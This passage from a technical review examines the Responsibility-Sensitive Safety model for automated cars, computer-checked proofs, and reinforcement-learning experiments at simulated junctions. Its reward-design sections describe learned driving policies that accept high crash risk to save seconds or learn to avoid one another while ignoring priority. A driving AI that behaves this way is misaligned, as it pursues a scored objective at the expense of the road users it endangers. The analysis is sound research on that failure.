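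Suppose a car without priority approaches at 8 m/s (29 km/h) with 4 m/s² of guaranteed braking. During the response time it travels 4.25 m and speeds up to 9 m/s, and it then needs 10.1 m to stop. The traffic with priority can therefore ignore it as long as it is at least 14.4 m from the other route. Once it is closer than that, the car must begin its proper response, unless one of the other two conditions holds.

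The second condition allows a car to pull out in front of traffic that has priority. Suppose it has edged into the junction and could stop there. A car approaching on the main road at 50 km/h needs 34.9 m to stop under the same assumptions, so any longer gap counts as safe under RSS. If the gap then becomes too short, the car on the main road must brake. The European Union's rule for crossing traffic requires 53 m at this speed.

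Much of the difference comes from the response time. Half a second may be enough for a computer but is too short for most people, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that human and automated drivers need different parameters. With the EU rule's 1.5 seconds and the other RSS values unchanged, the main-road driver needs 58.7 m. An automated car that assumes human drivers react as fast as it does would pull out into gaps that leave them too little room.

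Priority determines who must brake, but it does not entitle anyone to drive into a vehicle that is already in the way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express this as "right of way is given, not taken". In their example, a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, and another car approaches on green, far enough away to stop. RSS requires the approaching car to brake. It must also brake for a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing against a red signal while the car still has its safe distance. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is closer, the driver is not responsible for the collision under RSS.

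How these rules apply depends on the other vehicle's route, which is often unclear at a junction. Under RSS, the car must satisfy the rules for every route the other vehicle might take. A car waiting to pull out would therefore have to allow for the possibility that an approaching vehicle signalling a turn will carry straight on.

### How hidden areas limit speed

At many junctions a wall or a parked van hides the crossing traffic. RSS lets a car assume an upper limit on the speed of whatever it can't see, and this limit depends on the place and on who has priority. If the car had to allow for any speed, it could never pull out, because a fast enough vehicle could arrive from beyond any line of sight.

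A car edging out into a main road might assume that hidden traffic travels at no more than 60 km/h. With the response time of 0.5 seconds and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², a vehicle at that speed needs 47.6 m to stop, so the car must be able to see that far along the road before it enters. For hidden traffic at 80 km/h, it would need to see 79 m. If the designer takes the posted limit as the upper bound on a road where people habitually speed, the proof won't cover the speeding drivers, who are the most likely to cause trouble. The lane-change rule in UN Regulation 157 is more cautious, as it allows for vehicles beyond sensor range travelling 30 km/h above the limit.

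The assumption also applies to the car itself, which must not approach a blind spot faster than others may expect. RSS does not otherwise require a car to obey the posted limit. A car could drive at 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and satisfy every definition if it left a long enough gap and had a clear view.

More often, RSS requires a car to drive below the limit. If a stationary vehicle could be waiting just out of sight around a bend, the car has to be able to stop within the stretch of road it can see. Setting v_f to zero in the formula for d_min and solving for the car's own speed gives the highest speed allowed for a visible distance d. With guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and the other values as before, the result is

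v = √(8d + 6) − 3

with v in m/s and d in metres.

| Visible distance (m) | Highest speed, guaranteed braking 4 m/s² (km/h) | Highest speed, guaranteed braking 6 m/s² (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 23 | 27 |
| 20 | 36 | 43 |
| 30 | 46 | 55 |

On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, a car that can see only 20 m ahead should therefore be travelling at 36 or 43 km/h, depending on its brakes. The same calculation applies to a car without priority at a blind corner. If it can see the crossing road only from 5 m away, it must have slowed to about 14 km/h by that point to be sure of stopping before it reaches that road.

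RSS makes an exception for vehicles that hide others on a motorway. A van may conceal a stationary car, and to be sure of avoiding it, a follower would have to leave its whole stopping distance behind the van. At 108 km/h, that distance is 45 m even with unusually good braking of 10 m/s² and no response time, and drivers routinely leave less. The model lets the follower assume that the van's driver is keeping a safe distance too. If the van swerves at the last moment and reveals the stationary car, the follower may crash without having broken any rule.

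Children behind parked cars are a harder case. With 1 m between the parked cars and the side of a passing car, a child running at 2 m/s is in the car's path after half a second, before the car has begun to brake. A rule that excluded every such collision would stop traffic. RSS allows the driver to assume that hidden pedestrians won't dash out. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, preferred an assumption that varies with circumstances. The risk of a child running out is low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and very high when a ball has just rolled into the street, in which case the car should slow to a crawl. This is closer to what good drivers do, but it depends on estimates of risk that a proof can't supply.

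### What the guarantee covers

In the planning model, a vehicle that always makes the proper response never causes a collision, provided that it senses its surroundings correctly and other road users stay within the assumed limits. Such a vehicle will not hit a car it is following, however badly the front driver behaves, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or roll backwards.

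In more complicated traffic, the guarantee depends on what "cause" means. RSS holds a road user responsible for an accident if that road user failed to make the proper response, so a compliant car is by definition never responsible. It took a proof to show that, without hidden areas, two road users cannot collide unless at least one of them has broken the rules. This no longer holds where something blocks the view. In the example of the swerving van, the follower crashed without breaking any rules, and the van, which had broken them, was not in the crash.

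Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions happen if every road user follows the rules, including the rules for hidden areas. They call this result utopia. In the van example, the van would have kept its distance and braked in time. The result is reassuring because it shows that the rules don't conflict with one another. But an automated car will share the road with people who don't know the RSS rules, so the result is little help in estimating how many crashes that car will be in.

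### Proofs checked by computer

The original proofs are short arguments on paper. Since then, two groups have rebuilt parts of them in software that checks every logical step.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In each cycle of their model, each car picks any acceleration within its limits if the gap is safe, but the rear car must brake if the gap is too short. Both cars then move according to the equations of motion until the next decision. Strauss and Mitsch proved that no sequence of these choices leads to a collision. The proof depends on showing that, after every cycle, the point where the rear car could stop is behind the point where the front car could stop.

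They also proved that d_min is the smallest safe distance. If the rear car starts any closer, some permitted sequence of events ends in a crash. A shorter safe gap therefore requires better brakes, a quicker response or milder assumptions about the other driver. Strauss and Mitsch obtained matching results for two cars that meet head-on in one lane, where both have to brake.

Their software also generates monitors, which compare what a car does with what the proven model allows. In one simulated test, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash that followed. The same kind of check works for a neural network because it depends only on the car's motion, not on how the controller produced it.

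In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, the French group Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant, and found mistakes in the original argument. On their reading, the pen-and-paper proof infers that two cars did not collide during an interval because the front car was ahead at the beginning and at the end. This does not follow, since the rear car's position could pass the front car's and fall back within the interval. The theorem is still true, but proving it took a different argument and 700 lines of proof code. Extending it to any number of cars in a lane took only about 100 more. The sideways proof, which the original paper had treated as straightforward, required 64 separate cases.

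Neither group checked the junction rules. Strauss and Mitsch covered only motion along a lane, and Crisafulli and colleagues list crossings as future work. For junctions, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state only that the earlier induction is easily shown to hold. They may be right, as they were about following distance. But the claim still needs checking, because their proof for two cars in a single lane had gaps, and crossing routes involve more cases and harder geometry.

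### Slopes, ice and imperfect sensors

A mathematical proof applies to real driving only to the extent that road conditions match its equations. Koopman and colleagues examined how well they match in a joint project with Intel, which funded the research and was Mobileye's parent company at the time. They confirmed the distance formula for ordinary situations and listed ways real cars depart from it.

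Downhill slopes and bends both reduce braking. On a 10 percent downhill gradient, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 1 m/s². In the 60 km/h example, the rear car's guaranteed braking falls from 4 to 3 m/s² and the front car's from 8 to 7, which raises the minimum gap from 30 m to about 40 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total and the bend uses 6, only about 5.3 m/s² remains for braking. Hot brakes, worn tyres and wet brake discs reduce braking further, often without the car's computer detecting it.

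Cars need a much longer following distance on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated that a car on ice at 90 km/h would need to stay more than 500 m behind a car travelling at the same speed on a good surface. This difference in grip can occur on the same road, when one car brakes on a cleared wheel track while the other has its tyres on ice half a metre to the side. A car that always left 500 m would be safe, but nobody would buy it.

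They also found a flaw in the formula. If the rear car has much better brakes than the front car, the two can collide while both are still braking, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point lies behind the front car's. Suppose both vehicles travel at 60 km/h, and the front one is a lorry that can brake at no more than 5 m/s², while the car behind it can guarantee 8 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of 0.3 m. The car needs 2.9 m, because it is still going faster than the lorry for more than a second after it starts to brake.

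This does not contradict the computer-checked proofs. Strauss and Mitsch require the rear car's guaranteed braking to be weaker than the front car's maximum, and Crisafulli and colleagues use the same braking limits for both cars. The problem arises only if a developer adjusts b_max to suit each vehicle ahead, as they may be tempted to do to shorten gaps behind lorries. Koopman and colleagues supply an extra formula for these cases.

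To address the larger problem of changing conditions, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving into many small sets of conditions, such as 54 to 56 mph on a flat, dry, divided highway. Engineers would calculate a safe distance for the worst case within each set, and the car would switch between sets as conditions changed. The proof would then hold as long as the car had picked the right set. Koopman and colleagues admit that uncertainty remains because it shifts to the choice of set, but sensors, maps and weather reports can help determine whether the road is icy. A car could also test its brakes lightly from time to time.

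Sensing errors undermine the guarantee more directly. If the car overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s in the 60 km/h example, the calculated gap is 2.1 m too short. If it misses the front car altogether, it calculates no gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can test sensing on recorded data, because a car's decisions affect what it sees much less than they affect what other drivers do. They also want at least two independent systems to detect every object. On this basis, they expect about 100,000 hours of recordings to be enough for a target of one fatality per billion hours.

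If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But heavy rain can affect a camera and a lidar together, and two networks trained on similar recordings may overlook the same unusual vehicle. Koopman and colleagues add that a run of bad measurements is always possible, and a car that has to brake within half a second doesn't have time to average them out.

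RSS is also difficult to apply to learned policies, because it needs the distance and speed of every nearby vehicle and an end-to-end network may output only a path. Checking such a network against RSS requires an added component that measures those quantities. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that component, which is probably a neural network too.

### Who chooses the numbers

RSS gives a formula but no official values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them, because doing so means deciding what drivers may reasonably expect of one another. If b_max, the hardest braking assumed of the front car, is too low, the guarantee fails more often. In the 60 km/h example, the gap needed rises from 30.2 to 33.7 m if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, so a follower that kept only 30.2 m could hit it. Koopman and colleagues point out that a few cars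 can brake harder than about 10 m/s², especially those with upgraded tyres or brakes.

A high b_max is cautious, but it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. With no upper limit on braking, the rear car must allow for the front car stopping instantly, and the minimum gap at 60 km/h grows to 47.6 m. If cars are 4.5 m long, one lane can then carry about 1,150 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,730 at a gap of 30.2 m and 2,760 at a gap of 17.2 m. These figures assume that every car keeps exactly to its minimum gap, and real traffic is less regular. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into long gaps, and the automated car then has to drop back again.

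Quick responses recover some of this loss. Crisafulli and colleagues calculated following distances for guaranteed braking of 5.8 m/s², maximum braking of 11 m/s² and acceleration of 3.5 m/s². At 50 km/h, a typical human response time of 1 second requires a gap of 33 m, more than the 28 m given by the two-second rule. With a computer's response time, which they put at 0.03 seconds, the required gap falls to 9 m. That response time seems optimistic for a whole vehicle, which has to recognise the danger and build up brake pressure as well as compute.

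They also proved that a car may use its actual acceleration in the formula instead of the maximum. With the 1-second response, a car holding a steady 50 km/h then needs 22 m instead of 33 m, and it can ease off gradually where the original rule would make it brake. With the 0.03-second response, the distance falls by only about a metre, because the car has hardly any time to accelerate.

The engineering association IEEE published its standard 2846 in 2022. The standard lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard a vehicle ahead might brake, how fast a hidden vehicle might approach and how long its driver might take to respond. It does not set the values or require developers to use RSS. The standard makes two companies' models easier to compare, since both must state what they assume. But both could follow it even if one left a gap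 of 17 m and the other left 30 m in the same situation.

### Blame and harm

A road safety agency counts deaths and injuries, whereas RSS determines who broke the rules. A car may be blameless under RSS even if it is often hit because it brakes in ways that surprise the drivers behind it, but its passengers would be safer in a more predictable car. Requiring a policy only to avoid blame also creates little incentive to leave extra room for a driver who is obviously drunk.

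Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection with their fifth rule. If another road user fails to respond properly, the car must look for a way to avoid a collision, such as braking for a vehicle that is drifting into its lane. The car assumes that the other vehicle will keep accelerating or braking as it is now. If it finds a way to avoid the collision, it must take it unless doing so would break its duties towards anyone else. It can't, for example, swerve into the path of a cyclist to escape a collision for which someone else would be responsible.

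RSS requires a car with priority to take evasive action only if this would avoid the collision completely. Suppose a driver pulls out of a side street so late that a car on the main road can't avoid hitting the vehicle, though hard braking would cut the impact speed from 50 to 30 km/h. The RSS definitions let the car on the main road continue normally, because no manoeuvre meets their requirements for an escape. The EU regulation requires the car to slow down for pedestrians and cyclists even when a collision is unavoidable. A developer who builds a safety filter from RSS has to add such a rule separately.

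## Reinforcement learning experiments at simulated intersections

RSS excludes gaps that are too short, but it does not determine which of the remaining gaps a car should take or how long it should wait for one. With reinforcement learning, a policy learns both through thousands of simulated crossings, many of which end in a crash.

### The crossing decision

A car starting from rest takes 3.5 seconds to travel the 12 m across a two-lane road. In that time, a vehicle on the main road covers about 48 m at 50 km/h and 67 m at 70 km/h.

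If such a vehicle is 55 m away and travelling at 50 km/h, it arrives after 4.0 seconds, half a second after the crossing car has cleared its path. At 70 km/h it arrives after 2.8 seconds, when the crossing car has covered only 8 of its 12 m. A policy that estimates the speed at 50 km/h when it is 70 will pull out and cause a crash unless the approaching driver brakes.

Measuring the speed perfectly doesn't solve the problem, because the speed can change. From the same position and the same speed of 50 km/h at the moment of decision, a vehicle covers 60 m during the crossing if its driver accelerates at 2 m/s², but only 30 m if the driver brakes at 3 m/s², perhaps to turn off or to let the waiting car out.

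### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the state s, such as the position and speed of every vehicle near the junction
- the action a, such as waiting, going or a particular acceleration
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward r(s, a)
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

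Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. Positions and speeds alone do not meet this condition at a junction, because the next state also depends on what other drivers intend. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use a common remedy, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy receives only an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the true state. The policy has to infer intentions from clues, such as a car slowing slightly before a turn. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua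 (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, doubted that such extensions were enough, given how unpredictably people drive. They pointed out that some training methods, which adjust the policy directly from each trip's total reward, do not need the Markov assumption.

An early experiment shows most of the strengths and weaknesses of the approach. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action. They compared it with a hand-written rule based on time to collision, using 10,000 trials of each of five manoeuvres in the traffic simulator SUMO. In the four easier manoeuvres, the network that decided only when to go collided 7 times in 40,000 trials. In the fifth, crossing a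 busy six-lane road, the rule had been tuned to avoid every collision and crossed within the 20-second limit in only 39 percent of trials. The network crossed in time in 98 percent of trials but crashed in 0.84 percent. When obstacles hid some of the traffic, a network that could also creep forward learned to do so, but it still crashed in 4 to 7 percent of trials.

### Three recent experiments

A collision can happen well after the action that caused it, which makes that action hard to identify. Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, therefore trained a second network that uses the last ten states and actions to predict the risk that a crossing will end in a collision. The predicted risk is part of the reward at every step. The network is a transformer, which learns how much weight to give each of the ten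 moments, with a fixed bias towards recent ones. All else being equal, the oldest moment gets about a sixth of the newest one's weight. In one test situation, changing the latest action from full acceleration to full braking lowered the predicted risk from 0.99 to 0.29. Without the bias, the same change lowered it only from 0.042 to 0.039.

Dong and Guo used SUMO to simulate a single four-way junction with a speed limit of 36 km/h and traffic volumes from Colorado Springs. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead, controls each car until it is 30 m from the junction, where the learned policy takes over. Over 1,500 test rounds, cars waited 51 seconds on average and 0.1 percent collided. An earlier reinforcement learning method, in which cars choose only between stopping and going, had an average wait of 62 seconds and a collision rate of 0.19 percent.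 A first-come, first-served rule had no collisions but an average wait of 199 seconds.

The risk predictor probably explains little of the improvement in safety. In a separate comparison, Dong and Guo measured a collision rate of 0.061 percent with the predictor and 0.068 percent without it. A version without the bias had a rate of 0.076 percent, slightly worse than having no predictor. The policy also controls every car close to the junction, so its task is closer to traffic control than to driving, because it never has to deal with other drivers' intentions.

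In *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025), an upper network chooses one of up to 12 target points within 20 m once a second, and a lower network moves the car towards it in steps of 0.1 seconds. For each target, a third network predicts how the car and the five nearest vehicles will move over the next second. It makes a separate prediction for each target because other drivers may brake if the car pulls out but not if it waits. If the car's predicted outline overlaps with that of any other vehicle, the program rules that target out.

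Huang tested a policy on left turns, right turns and straight crossings in the simulator SMARTS, with 50 different traffic flows for each. The policy succeeded in 94.7 percent of the 150 tests and collided in 3.3 percent, or five tests. The best of three standard algorithms succeeded in 74.0 percent and collided in 10.0 percent, while the other two collided in about 30 percent. Huang does not give waiting times or say what model drove the other vehicles.

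Removing the collision check raised the collision rate to 11.3 percent, and predicting that other vehicles would keep a constant speed raised it to 8.7 percent. Learned prediction therefore seems to help, although five collisions in 150 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 8 percent. The one-second horizon is short for a 3.5-second crossing. A vehicle 48 m away at 50 km/h gets 14 m closer in the first second, so the check finds no overlap. The upper network must therefore have learned to wait without it.

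Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues gave their policy a harder task. The policy drives using a simulated camera and lidar in CARLA, a simulator with realistic images, and is tested at one T-junction and two four-way junctions that were not part of its training. It controls only acceleration, while a separate program steers. The other vehicles vary in size, speed and position within the lane. CARLA's rule-based Traffic Manager presumably drives them. It also serves as an expert adviser during training, with access to the exact state of all traffic.

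The policy estimates the spread of possible rewards for each action, using several output branches trained on different samples of experience. If the branches disagree, the situation is unfamiliar. If the worse outcomes of the chosen action vary widely, the situation is risky even if it is familiar, as at a blind corner. When either measure is high compared with its recent values, the expert takes over for five steps, and the policy must then drive without the expert for five steps.

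Compared with training the same type of network without an expert, this training raised the success rate from 67 to 74 percent at three-quarters of the maximum traffic and from 55 to 61 percent in full traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues trained each version three times from different random starting points and evaluated every result three times. The standard deviations were between 3 and 7 percentage points, so the gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Advice lasting a single step brought no clear benefit, and allowing advice during 75 percent of training made the policy worse than having no expert. A simple safety filter that stopped the car whenever the policy's uncertainty was unusually high raised success further, to 76 percent in the lighter traffic and 67 percent in full traffic.

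| | Dong and Guo | Huang | Abouelazm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | SUMO | SMARTS | CARLA |
| Test layouts | 1, as in training | 3 scenarios, as in training | 3, new to the policy |
| Tests | 1,500 rounds | 150 crossings | 9 evaluation runs per traffic level |
| Success | not given | 94.7% | 74% and 61% |
| Collisions | 0.1% | 3.3% | not given separately |
| Average wait | 51 s | not given | not given |

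The last experiment's failure rates, 26 and 39 percent, combine collisions, leaving the road and running out of time. A policy that crashes and one that never moves would therefore get the same score.

### Reckless and frozen policies

The earlier example, in which a policy accepted a 1 percent risk of a crash to avoid a ten-second wait, is one case of a general formula. Let G be the reward for arriving, C the penalty for a collision and c the cost of each second of delay. Going now, with crash probability p, earns (1 − p)G − pC on average. Waiting T seconds for a safe gap earns G − cT. Going now therefore scores higher whenever

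p < cT / (G + C)

Isele and colleagues set the reward at +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Ignoring the discount factor, a policy trained on these rewards should accept a crash probability of up to 4.5 percent to avoid a ten-second wait. The trained policy crashed far less often, probably because a safe gap usually appeared sooner in the simulator.

Huang's lower network loses 1 point for a collision and 0.05 points for every tenth of a second, and gains 1 point for reaching its target. If the smaller reward terms are left out, a 50 percent chance of a crash is worth accepting to save two seconds, and a certain crash is worth accepting to save more than four. This matters less for Huang's full system, which checks for collisions and chooses a new target every second. But the three standard algorithms trained on the same reward with the far side of the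 junction as their target, which may be part of the reason they crashed so often. The reward in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes 100 points for arriving and −50 for a collision. On those two terms alone, a policy that crashed in 60 percent of its attempts and arrived in the rest would still score higher on average than one that stayed put.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined nine published reward functions and found that seven gave a higher reward to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. They roughly estimated that, even under the strictest function, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US before its reward fell below that of a parked car.

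Raising the collision penalty to make a policy safer can produce one that doesn't move. Early in training, almost every attempt to cross fails, so standing still earns the most reward, and a car that stands still gets no practice at crossing. Published examples of frozen learned policies are scarce, probably because researchers adjust the reward until the car drives. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

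Very large penalties also make learning statistically difficult, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2016. Suppose ordinary trips score between −1 and 1, and the designer wants no more than one accident per million trips. The penalty must then be well above a million points, or accidents at that rate will hardly affect the average score. With a penalty r of 10 million and an accident probability p of one in a million, the variance of a trip's score is about pr², or 100 million. The standard deviation is 10,000 points, far larger than the difference of a point or two between good and bad driving. Estimating the average score to within about 1 point takes 100 million trips. The researchers concluded that hard safety limits belong outside the learned part of the system.

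Another approach is to penalise danger before it becomes a collision. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, used RSS distances to measure risk between vehicles on the same road, and time to collision for vehicles on crossing paths. Before weighting, the penalty is zero for a time to collision of 7 seconds or more, 0.3 points at 3.5 seconds, and the maximum of 1 point at 0.7 seconds or less. They removed the penalty for running out of time, since a car may have good reason to wait, but kept a substantial reward for progress, because too small a reward could lead the policy to remain stationary.

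One study compared three rewards at junctions in the CARLA simulator that the policies had not seen in training, keeping the network and the amount of training the same. With half the maximum traffic, a policy rewarded for progress and obeying traffic rules collided in 42.5 percent of trials. Adding terms for driving style and comfort reduced this to 35.5 percent, and then adding a risk term reduced it to 19.6 percent. The policy with the risk term was also the fastest of the three, so its lower collision rate did not come from driving slowly. However, it left the road in 7.3 percent of trials, compared with 0.2 percent without the risk term. With maximum traffic, it collided in 38.8 percent of trials.

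### Layouts, traffic and sensors

Testing a policy at the junction where it was trained overstates how well it will perform elsewhere. Isele and colleagues tested their networks on new manoeuvres without further training. A network trained to turn right succeeded in 99 percent of right turns, but in only 59 percent of attempts to cross the six-lane road. Dong and Guo tested one layout, and Huang tested the same three scenarios used in training. The CARLA experiments are a better test because they used three new junctions, though that is still a small sample.

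Scripted traffic is a bigger problem, because simulated drivers can give way too readily. Dong and Guo point out that vehicles following the Intelligent Driver Model may brake hard and stop inside the junction to avoid a conflict. During training they counted any car that came almost to a halt there as a collision, and the collision rate settled at about 3 percent. They dropped this rule for testing and reported a rate of 0.1 percent. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since a policy still tries out random actions during training, but the low test rate may partly reflect other cars braking to avoid a collision. Under the EU rule, forcing traffic with priority to brake can be a failure even if nobody crashes.

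One alternative to scripted drivers is self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained such a policy on a map of Tartu in Estonia. They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would have collided if neither had changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters, whereas a human driver in its place would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other but not who has priority, which the reward did not require them to learn.

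Most of these policies also receive perfect information. Dong and Guo's policy receives the queue length and waiting time for every direction of travel, which no single car could observe. Sisask and colleagues call perfect observation a fundamental limitation of their work, because real sensors make errors and walls hide vehicles. Some CARLA policies relied instead on simulated cameras and lidar, which still leave out much of what happens on real roads. Their success rates were much lower than Huang's, although differences in traffic and junctions may account for some of that.

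### Collisions per million miles

Dong and Guo measured a collision rate of 0.1 percent per crossing. If a car with that rate crossed one unsignalised intersection per mile and never crashed anywhere else, it would have 1,000 crashes per million miles. Police in the United States record roughly 6 million crashes a year over a little more than 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 2 per million miles.

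The comparison is crude because police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas a simulator counts every contact, and because the human figure includes motorways. But even if the true human rate were 5 crashes per million miles and the car met such a junction only every ten miles, the car would crash 20 times as often as people do. If we again assume one junction per mile, the 7 collisions in 40,000 trials from 2017 correspond to 175 crashes per million miles.

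Researchers could at least measure these rates precisely by simulating more driving. A policy would have to complete about 3 million crossings without a collision to show with 95 percent confidence that it crashes less than once per million crossings. That is feasible, since one of the Tartu policies gathered the equivalent of 630 years of driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

Gigaflow, an earlier and larger self-play system, drove more than 3 million simulated km between incidents, according to Sisask and colleagues. That is about 0.5 collisions or departures from the road per million miles, a quarter of the US rate for police-recorded crashes. But the traffic around it consisted of its own copies, and the Tartu experiment shows that copies can avoid one another well while ignoring the right of way.

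## Experiments that add explicit constraints to learned policies

A policy trained only on a reward will risk a collision whenever the expected gain outweighs the penalty, so researchers have tried to impose safety requirements more directly. Some adjust the penalty during training until the policy stays within a set limit on average over many drives. Others check every action while the car drives, which can prevent collisions at every step if the model of the traffic is right. A third group writes traffic rules in formal logic, which by itself only measures how well a policy complies.

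### Letting training set the penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two separate totals for each drive: a reward for progress and comfort, and a cost for whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions. If J_R and J_C are the expected totals for a policy π, training tries to solve

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. In practice, the training program maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d). The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the program updates it:

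λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it. The designer chooses a tolerable collision rate and no longer has to guess which penalty will produce it.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this standard formulation bounds the expected total cost. If d allows an average of six seconds of tailgating per drive, a policy may tailgate for a full minute in every tenth drive and never in the others. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a stricter variant in which the multiplier λ(s) depends on the state, so each traffic situation has its own penalty weight. But all these weights have to be learned, and the weight for a situation that was rare in training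 may be wrong.

### A cyclist in front and a tailgater behind

Braking for a cyclist makes a rear-end collision more likely if another car is following too closely. When a policy is trained with a constraint against each collision, the corrections for the two constraints can point in opposite directions and partly cancel out. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a case in the CARLA simulator. The junction has traffic lights, but a cyclist may run the red light at 5 to 7 m/s, or hesitate and then go. One car follows 1 m behind the learned policy's car, and another drives alongside and changes lanes freely.

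Their method multiplies each constraint's price by a weight between 0 and 1:

w = σ(ln λ + ρ + 3Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and Δ measures how dangerous the current action is. The fixed priority ρ is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. If all three multipliers are 1 and nothing dangerous is happening, the weights are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12, so the cyclist counts about four times as much as the car behind. The weights apply only during training, and afterwards the network drives without a filter.

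| Training method | Drives with a collision | With the cyclist | With the car alongside | With the car behind | Time to destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 44% | 36% | 8% | 0% | 14.7 s |
| Standard multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) | 23% | 16% | 1% | 6% | 17.9 s |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 16.9 s |

All three methods build on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. BAP-SRL took about two seconds longer than plain PPO and drove less smoothly. When Lian and colleagues gave all three road users the same priority, the collision rate doubled from 9 to 18 percent, so a good part of the improvement comes from how people chose to rank the road users. The 9 percent figure is based on 100 test drives and is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 16 percent.

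The policy also collided 10 to 20 times as often as its limits allowed. Each collision counted for 50 points, and the limit for each road user was 0.1 points per drive, or one collision in 500 drives. One reason for the excess may be that training lasted only 20 rounds. At a collision rate of 4 percent, the average penalty is 2 points, and with the step size of 0.035 the weight on collisions rises by just 0.07 per round. Policies trained with a constraint therefore still need to be tested against it.

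### One filtering step

When a policy proposes an unacceptable action, many safety filters substitute the nearest action that satisfies the constraint. One common constraint uses a control barrier function h, a safety margin that is positive or zero whenever the car is safe. The filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(present state)

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the margin may shrink. If this holds at every step, the margin never becomes negative.

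Suppose the car must keep a gap of 3 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel, and the filter acts ten times a second with κ = 0.2. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car needs 25.5 m. It is 27 m behind a vehicle travelling at 13 m/s, so its margin is 1.5 m, and the margin after the next step must be at least 1.2 m. In 0.1 seconds the gap shrinks to 26.8 m, and an acceleration of a changes the car's speed to 15 + 0.1a. The new margin is

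26.8 − 3 − 1.5 × (15 + 0.1a) = 1.3 − 0.15a

which is at least 1.2 m if a is no more than 0.67 m/s². If the policy proposes 0.5 m/s², the filter leaves the action alone. If it proposes 1 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0.67.

This filter can act too late. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. By the same calculation, the filter first makes the car brake when the gap falls below 63 m. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 75 m to stop, so it will crash even though it satisfied the constraint at every step until then.

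A better filter checks, for each possible action, whether the car could take that action now and then brake fully to a stop without a collision. When the car is 77 m from the stationary vehicle, it will be 74 m away after one step. To stop in that distance, it must by then be travelling at no more than √(2 × 6 × 74), or 29.8 m/s, so the filter requires braking of at least 2 m/s². A filter based on the RSS minimum distance can serve the same purpose.

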